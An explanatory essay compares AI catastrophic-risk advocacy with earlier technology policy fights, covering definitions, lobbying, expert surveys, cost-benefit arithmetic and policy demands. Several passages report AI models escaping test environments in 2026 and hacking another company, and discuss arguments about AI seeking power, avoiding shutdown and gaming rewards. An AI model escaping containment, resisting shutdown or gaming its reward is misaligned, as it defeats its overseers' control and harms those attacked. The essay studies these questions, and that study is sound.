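# Catastrophic-risk concern in AI policy advocacy, compared with earlier technology policy

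## Catastrophic-risk advocacy and ordinary technology policy

Some people try to shape government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear it could kill very many people or end human control of the future. These risk-focused advocates include researchers, charities, campaigners and employees of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their demands range from published safety plans to an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

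Advocates focused on catastrophic risk have opponents on more than one side. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, with texts by two of its rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to growth that he believes would benefit everyone. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm that AI already does to marginalized people, and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text from each is a small sample of three movements, and many people hold views from more than one of them.

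Fear of catastrophe has driven technology policy before, most obviously over nuclear weapons. But most technology policy has dealt with smaller and more familiar harms, and US internet policy is a good example.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Thinning of the ozone layer was his example of a global but endurable danger, whereas an existential risk is global and allows no recovery. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined the term to cover both early human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence that permanently took control from people would therefore qualify, even if it kept everyone alive and fed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that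 humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early.

Bostrom argues that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of nearly everyone, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because extinction would also wipe out a future that might last a billion years. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, living about a century each, would add up to 10<sup>16</sup> lives over a billion years. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would therefore save an expected hundred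 million lives.

That result depends on assumptions that Bostrom states, namely that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who rejects these assumptions can still fear AI for the sake of the about eight billion people alive now, but cannot use this argument to claim that even a minute reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any other good deed.

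Catastrophic risk is a looser term for very large-scale harm that need not threaten human survival. Legislators have had to set numerical thresholds for it. Under California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. For example, a nerve agent attack that killed 60 subway passengers would qualify if a model had given the attacker expert-level help with the weapon.

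Congress defined these terms differently in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the act uses "existential risk" only for human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for events severe enough to harm or set back civilization worldwide. The 60 deaths fall far below that threshold. If a superintelligence kept people captive but well fed, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the federal one. A politician who votes for a law on "catastrophic risk" may therefore have accepted much less than the advocates who asked for it believe.

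### Inside and outside lobbying

Inside lobbying is influence through direct contact with officials, such as briefings, drafting and staff placements. For example, the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft federal safety bill among a few congressional offices in October 2026, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public found out because the news outlet Politico obtained a copy.

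Outside lobbying works through the public, using petitions, protests, advertising and elections. For example, in "Pacing the Frontier", an open statement of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

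Political scientists have studied what inside and outside lobbying are each good for. Kollman (1998), in *Outside Lobbying*, interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policy makers and concluded that leaders stir up the public largely to show Congress that an issue has popular support. *Lobbying, inside and out* presents a mathematical model with one politician and two groups, one wanting reform and the other defending the status quo. The groups use private contact (inside lobbying) to change the content of a proposal and public appeals (outside lobbying) to affect whether it survives. In the model, heavy inside spending goes with compromise, which benefits the defender of the status quo.

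If real legislatures work anything like that, money spent on inside lobbying mostly buys changes of wording. AI companies still spend modest sums. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records but well below what the older technology giants spend. Such disclosures show how much companies spent but are a poor guide to what officials conceded.

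### The internet as the ordinary case

In 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce that typified official thinking for years afterward. It held that government had helped finance the early internet, but that private companies had done most of the expansion and should continue to lead. In a message collected in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), President Clinton said he wanted competition and consumer choice to be the "defining features" of the new market. The disputes that followed were mostly about the parties' obligations to one another.

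Liability for online content is a typical issue in ordinary technology policy. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post accusing a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy screened what its users wrote. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2018 it made an exception for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Each step involved an identifiable injury, and the debate concerned free speech, the growth of an industry and redress for victims.

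Privacy and competition policy followed much the same pattern. A 1998 law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. That same year, the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, alleging that it had used its dominance in operating systems to crush a rival browser. The alleged victims were children in the first case, and a competitor and computer buyers in the second.

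Among earlier technology policy debates, the one over encryption came closest to a question of national survival. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would scramble telephone calls while government agencies held spare keys. It also restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Officials feared losing the ability to listen in on criminals and foreign powers. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) describes a coalition of pro-encryption groups that opposed them. The coalition had won by the end of the 1990s.

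Accounts differ on why. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* credits encryption's benefits for the economy, internet security and civil liberties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* treats one commercial argument as decisive, that government-held keys would stunt the US technology sector's growth abroad. On either account, the dispute could be settled without deciding whether humanity would survive. It resumed in 2016, when the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the San Bernardino attackers. That case also involved a known crime and a known phone.

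Earlier technology debates occasionally included fears of large-scale harm. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", in which a hostile state or terrorists would use computer networks to attack power, water or transport, but he was not warning of extinction. Ordinary disputes, in which one side alleges an injury and the two sides negotiate a settlement, continue today. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed that month to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general that its platforms harmed children, while admitting no wrongdoing.

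Decades of such disputes gave internet policy what political scientists call a policy subsystem, a network of legislators, agencies, companies, campaigners and experts who deal with one subject and know one another's positions. In a mature subsystem, people largely agree on the questions even when they disagree about the answers. AI policy is younger, and its participants often discuss different things under the same name. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two, a voter angry about a nearby data center and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

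### Other fields for comparison

Nuclear weapons are the oldest of the comparison fields. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) describe how scientists from the US bomb project helped found a federation in Washington, near the officials they hoped to influence, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago, for the public.

In 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on precautions. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, judges that their colleagues complied, as far as anyone can know.

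Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. From the 1980s, some writers warned that it might lead to tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, though nobody has built such a machine.

Some laboratories alter dangerous pathogens to study how a pandemic might start, and critics fear that a laboratory accident could cause one. The dispute drew public attention in 2011, after two teams made versions of a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets through the air.

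Chemists warned in 1974 that gases common in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of those gases. Greenhouse gases have been much harder to limit, because most of the world's energy still comes from coal, oil and gas.

### Five questions

Five questions help to explain why advocacy went differently in each field.

1. Has the harm happened? If so, advocates can point to victims. If not, they have to argue from theory, experiments or near misses.
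2. Who gives the warning? Officials who face a technical problem often turn to an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs about causes and remedies.
3. Who would pay for restraint? A cost that lands on a few rich firms creates well-organized opponents.
4. Who owns the technology? A government can halt its own program by order, but it needs a law or a bargain to halt a company's.
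5. What does the state want from it? Officials who expect a technology to bring growth or military power have a reason to discount warnings about it.

| Question | AI, late 2026 | US internet policy, 1990s to 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Has the harm happened? | Lesser harms, yes; mass death or lasting loss of control, no | Yes: libel, misuse of data, abuse of market power |
| Who gives the warning? | Developers' own staff and executives, outside scientists, charities | Injured people, civil liberties groups, rival firms, police |
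| Who would pay for restraint? | A few developers, their investors and suppliers, and users | Platforms, software makers and users |
| Who owns the technology? | Mostly a handful of companies | Mostly private companies, after early public funding |
| What does the state want from it? | Growth, and military and intelligence advantage | Growth in commerce, and access for police and spies |

Several of the answers for AI are less settled than they look in a table. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, which the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, but nobody died. Risk-focused advocates can present the episode as a small case of what they fear, while a skeptic can call it a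 familiar kind of security failure.

AI researchers also fit the idea of an epistemic community only loosely. Sundaram, drawing on work by Haydn Belfield, applies the term to them as a group that reflects on its own work and sets norms for it. They do some of that, but they disagree about both the source of the danger and the remedy. Their warnings are notable for coming from people close to the product. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

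After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to slow their work, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports their claim that the two companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit used the idea that consumers gain when firms compete, which had supported internet policy for two decades, as an argument against caution.

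Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies in full to about five to eight companies.

The US government wants to use AI and keep some control over it. In June 2026 the White House directed the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfare, and set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to *AI* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mintz. Although the administration disliked regulation, that same month it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from the public in a matter of weeks, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

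### Timeline, 2014 to December 2026

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015. Researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT and Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, and a one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and the Bletchley Park summit took place in November. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 that September. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took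 effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on July 21, and AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, OpenAI paused its most advanced training, and 20 governments and the European Union adopted A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists the call among the month's measures. The White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on September 29 (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026), and Trump launched the Super Intelligence Force in October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*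 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips on November 16, and Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1.

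## Showing that a danger is real before it has happened

The mass deaths that risk-focused advocates fear from AI have not occurred, so advocates cannot bring victims to a hearing. They rely on calculations, analogies, expert testimony, surveys, forecasts and smaller incidents. People who feared earlier technologies used much the same kinds of evidence, with very mixed results.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

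During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, but they knew enough nuclear physics to calculate whether it could happen. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives two accounts of the result. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran one of the project's laboratories, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, insisted in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible".

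Multiplying Compton's limit by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 gives about 7,000 expected deaths. The work was secret, so the public had no say and learned of the question only many years later.

Physicists had a similar argument in public in 1999, when press reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might destroy the Earth. A committee replied that cosmic rays had constantly bombarded the Moon without destroying it. A second team used the frequency of supernovae to put the risk below two in a hundred million, and called that safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. Even when specialists can calculate a risk, they may disagree about how much is acceptable.

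AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk. They lack a theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics, and nobody has ever dealt with a machine more capable than all of humanity. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is a person's judgment, even though it resembles Compton's three in a million.

### Nuclear winter and the attack on its models

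In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the climate after a nuclear war. They estimated how much smoke and dust the explosions and burning cities would put into the air, and used models developed for volcanic eruptions to calculate how much sunlight would get through. They found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C after an exchange of several thousand megatons. Sagan had already announced the danger in October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine.

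Critics attacked the nuclear winter model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model gave a milder and shorter cooling, more like autumn than winter. The physicist Russell Seitz called the whole affair politics posing as science, and Sagan had made that charge easier to believe by going to the press before publication. Sagan hurt his case again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across South Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do so.

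The nuclear winter hypothesis survived all this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite studies from 2007 to 2022 projecting that smoke from burning cities would linger for years, causing cold and drought that would kill most crops. They also cite two skeptics, including Seitz. They use one estimate that a US-Russian war would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman thinks that estimate is too high but still expects such a war to cause billions of deaths.

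Sagan's group was probably wrong about the size of the effect but right that it deserved study. Opponents treated the error as if it showed that the effect wasn't worth studying. Still, both sides were arguing about measurable things, such as how much soot a burning city produces and how high it rises, so later researchers could rerun the calculation with better models. Advocates worried about AI takeover have no comparable model.

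### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", imagined machines no bigger than large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they copied themselves uncontrollably, they might consume the living world, a prospect that became known as grey goo. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* in 2000 and urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

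Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would need more tiny fingers than could fit around the same spot, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells, shows that molecular assembly is possible. They continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, where Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

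In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering set aside the fear of "grey goo", in which self-copying machines multiply out of control, and recommended research on whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic. Eric Drexler, who had first raised the grey goo fear, wrote that year that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines.

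Smalley never proved that assemblers were impossible, and nanotechnology researchers had an interest in keeping a frightening story from threatening their funding. But other chemists found his reasoning convincing, and Drexler had no working device, not even a feeble one, to counter it, so officials who were not chemists could hardly have been expected to side with him.

Both sides of the AI debate now use old cases as analogies. A skeptic can cite grey goo, or Paul Berg, who led the call for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that it had been sensible to be careful without data. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, prefers the analogy of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned the day before its launch in 1986 that cold would make its seals fail, managers overruled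 them, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. These cases show how experts and officials can err in either direction, but finding out which case AI resembles requires evidence about AI.

### What experts say about AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included heads of leading AI companies, academics and politicians. The center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Unlike the letter two months earlier that had asked for a pause, it called for no particular policy, and it gave no probability, date or mechanism. People who disagreed about all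 of those could therefore sign it. The statement made the concern respectable, but it gave officials who fully agreed with it no guidance on what to do.

By September 2026 some experts were estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) described the wave of questions that followed. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date.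 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, if governments do not regulate and developers do not slow down together.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they concern different events, periods and conditions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a percentage sounds scientific, as if the expert had data that others lack. The figures are also easy to misreport. Her article, for example, at one point changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

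### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys at least include researchers who never post their fears online. The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, which in 2023 surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

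Other respondents were asked about humans failing to control AI, with the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The higher figure is odd because failure to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The groups were different people, but the result suggests that many respondents were picking a smallish round number. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because four differently worded questions all gave similar medians. The answers are robust evidence that many researchers do not dismiss the risk, but a legislator cannot use them to determine whether it is 5% or 0.5%.

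Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US AI association, refused to take part in the survey reported in Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and a commenter on the paper suspected that unworried researchers were more likely to ignore the invitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field, which could bias the results the other way. In Grace (2024), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

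For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in mid-2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked an open question about what one thing worried them most, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 4% named alignment and control and 3% named existential risk. This result fits with the AI Impacts survey better than it seems to, because a researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. But on this evidence, an advocate would be wrong to tell a senator that AI researchers are mainly worried about extinction.

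Later surveys seem to show more alarm, though their questions differed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no one took further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. Either more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize belief and are not measured frequencies.

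Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey, from November 2026, wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A person can hold that policy preference for reasons other than fear of extinction.

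*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. Attendees at a Harvard talk on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and their median answer was around 50%.

### Forecasters and an international panel

Forecasting tournaments gather estimates from specialists and from "superforecasters", people who have done well on earlier questions about world events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters. Individual answers ranged from under one in a million to more than a third, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

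Forecasters' good record on elections and wars may not carry over to an event with no precedent. They have also misjudged AI's progress before, although that is different from misjudging its danger. Shulman and Thornley mention predictions made in August 2021 about four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, results on two of them were outside the range that forecasters had been 90% sure of.

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the UN's climate panel. Governments commissioned it around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It covers dangers from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control and recommends no policies. Officials can use it to check whether an advocate is exaggerating the agreement among experts. There is little agreement on loss of control, the question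 that matters most to risk-focused advocates. The first edition recorded that some experts thought it implausible, others likely, and others improbable but bad enough to deserve attention. That edition also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

### The escapes of 2026

An incident is a different kind of evidence because outsiders can investigate it. In several cases in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments where developers were testing them. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, two models then broke into another company's systems.

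Before the escape, a skeptic could say that AI had escaped only in fiction and in experiments designed to make it happen. Since then, the argument has been about whether better-built test environments would solve the problem or whether developers cannot reliably contain systems that are good at hacking. Officials unwilling to act on a theory could now ask a company how it isolates its tests and whom it tells when that isolation fails. The AI employees' letter, the Anthropic chief executive's call for a slowdown and the governments' joint call for control of frontier models all followed within about ten weeks, though this does not prove that the escape caused them.

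Advocates cite AI incidents as warnings, much as nuclear arms-control advocates have long cited near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and false alarms at warning stations. A near miss shows that the first steps toward disaster are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about the later steps. For an AI system, breaking into one company is far easier than taking control from humanity. The public also hears mostly about the incidents that companies disclose, so a rising count may partly reflect greater honesty.

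### The cost-benefit argument

Some advocates argue that governments should act even if the danger is improbable. Suppose a disaster would kill 330 million people, about the population of the United States. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation. When US agencies write safety rules, they value a life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. At that value, the reduction would be worth about $3.3 trillion. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it avoids the assumptions behind Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

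Shulman and Thornley calculate a more careful version for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The package costs less than $400 billion, so the expected benefit exceeds the cost. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of that cost, and on the same assumptions it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

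The obvious objection is that nobody has measured the cut. Shulman and Thornley take the starting risks from published estimates, and they call the ones for AI "the most speculative". The cut of a tenth of a percentage point is their own judgment. They consider it a low bar that the measures plausibly meet, and admit that a full defense would need more detail than they give. The arithmetic works just as smoothly with other numbers:

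| Cut in the chance of the disaster | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,300 | $33 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 33 | $330 million |

A policy might raise the risk, for example by holding back careful developers while careless ones catch up. Its benefit would then be negative, however many lives were at stake.

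The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, tests how far the answer depends on the probability. His starting point is Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in the face of a 0.3% risk of death. In his model, spending on AI risk is worthwhile only if

*effectiveness × years available × value of the lives at stake > 1.*

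He assumes an effectiveness of one half, meaning that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He allows ten years. For the last term, he takes a 1% risk of extinction, assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and values the lives at stake in that half at 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product of the three terms is 3, so society should spend money to reduce the risk, and his full model recommends 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount is zero.

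Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with the other assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The objection about probability is therefore a good argument against any exact budget but a weaker reason to do nothing, since a skeptic has to be fairly confident that the risk is very low or that money cannot reduce it. Using their own economic model, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should sometimes give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

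These calculations also leave out many of AI's possible benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risk, because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. If those benefits include cures for common diseases, delaying them would also lead to deaths. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced mortality. The omitted benefits matter a great deal in judging a long moratorium, but little in judging a safety research budget, which delays nothing.

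### How strong does the argument have to be?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe is too weak for the influence it has on policy. As examples of that influence, he cites Britain's 2023 summit, the more than $600 million that one advocacy group received, and California's SB 1047. He criticizes the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would end up disempowering humanity.

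Thorstad accepts that power is useful. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Advocates therefore have to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care about people so little, that they would disempower everyone to get it. He finds the usual examples unconvincing. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. He replies that this was a very simple system, whereas language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

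He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which advocates sometimes cite as proof. The theorem holds, roughly, that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. A shut-down agent has no options, so most such agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that developers do not pick an AI's values at random. He also imagines adding a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to enter. Developers would then have an easy way to make AI safe, unless that conclusion is absurd, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict behavior.

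These are good objections to claims that catastrophe is nearly certain. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. The 2026 escapes weaken the complaint that the examples are all toys, because they involved far more capable systems than the tomato agent, but those systems did nothing close to disempowering humanity.

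*Nature*'s editors made a different objection in 2023, that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI does today and encourages investment in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that nobody has shown that this talk caused the investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the investment. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the argument about causes doesn't depend on his affiliation.

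Price answered the same editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home one who is would be much worse. He thinks people who want to dismiss extinction from AI likewise need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. Even if all of Thorstad's objections succeed, they refute arguments for the danger without showing that its probability is anywhere near that low.

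Price's rule admits too many dangers. In 2000 nobody could have shown that the chance of grey goo was below 1 in 10 million either. His advice to listen to experts helps where most specialists agree, as they more or less did about assemblers, but AI specialists are divided. The rule is also about which dangers deserve attention, and giving a danger attention takes little effort. Requiring companies to report escapes places a small burden on them, and the incidents of 2026 and a modest probability of worse ones can justify it. An international ban on superintelligence would do far more harm if the fear proved mistaken, so its supporters need correspondingly better evidence.

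## Choosing what to ask for: a pause, safety rules or a ban

Advocates who agree that AI could kill very many people may ask governments for different things. Some want more money for safety research, which hardly anyone opposes. Others want a ban on superintelligence, which would end the main project of several very rich companies. The table lists the usual demands from mildest to strictest.

| Demand | What someone must verify | Who bears the cost | How hard it is to win |
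|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for safety research | That grants pay for real safety work | Taxpayers | Easy, since no company loses by it |
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | That reports are true and complete | Developers, in staff time and embarrassment | Fairly easy; California has done it |
| Testing before release | That the tests would catch the danger | Developers, through delay | Harder, because someone has to set the pass mark |
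| Licensing | That the developer has shown its model to be safe, and that nobody trains without a license | Developers, especially new ones | Hard; it needs a strong regulator and can look like protection for established firms |
| A conditional power to slow development | That the trigger has occurred, and later that work has slowed | Almost nobody until officials use it | Easier than a halt, but people will fight over the trigger |
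| A moratorium | That nobody is doing the forbidden work | Developers, investors and people waiting for the benefits | Hard, unless it is short and narrow |
| A permanent ban | The same, indefinitely | The same people, and later generations | Hardest, since no evidence of safety could end it |

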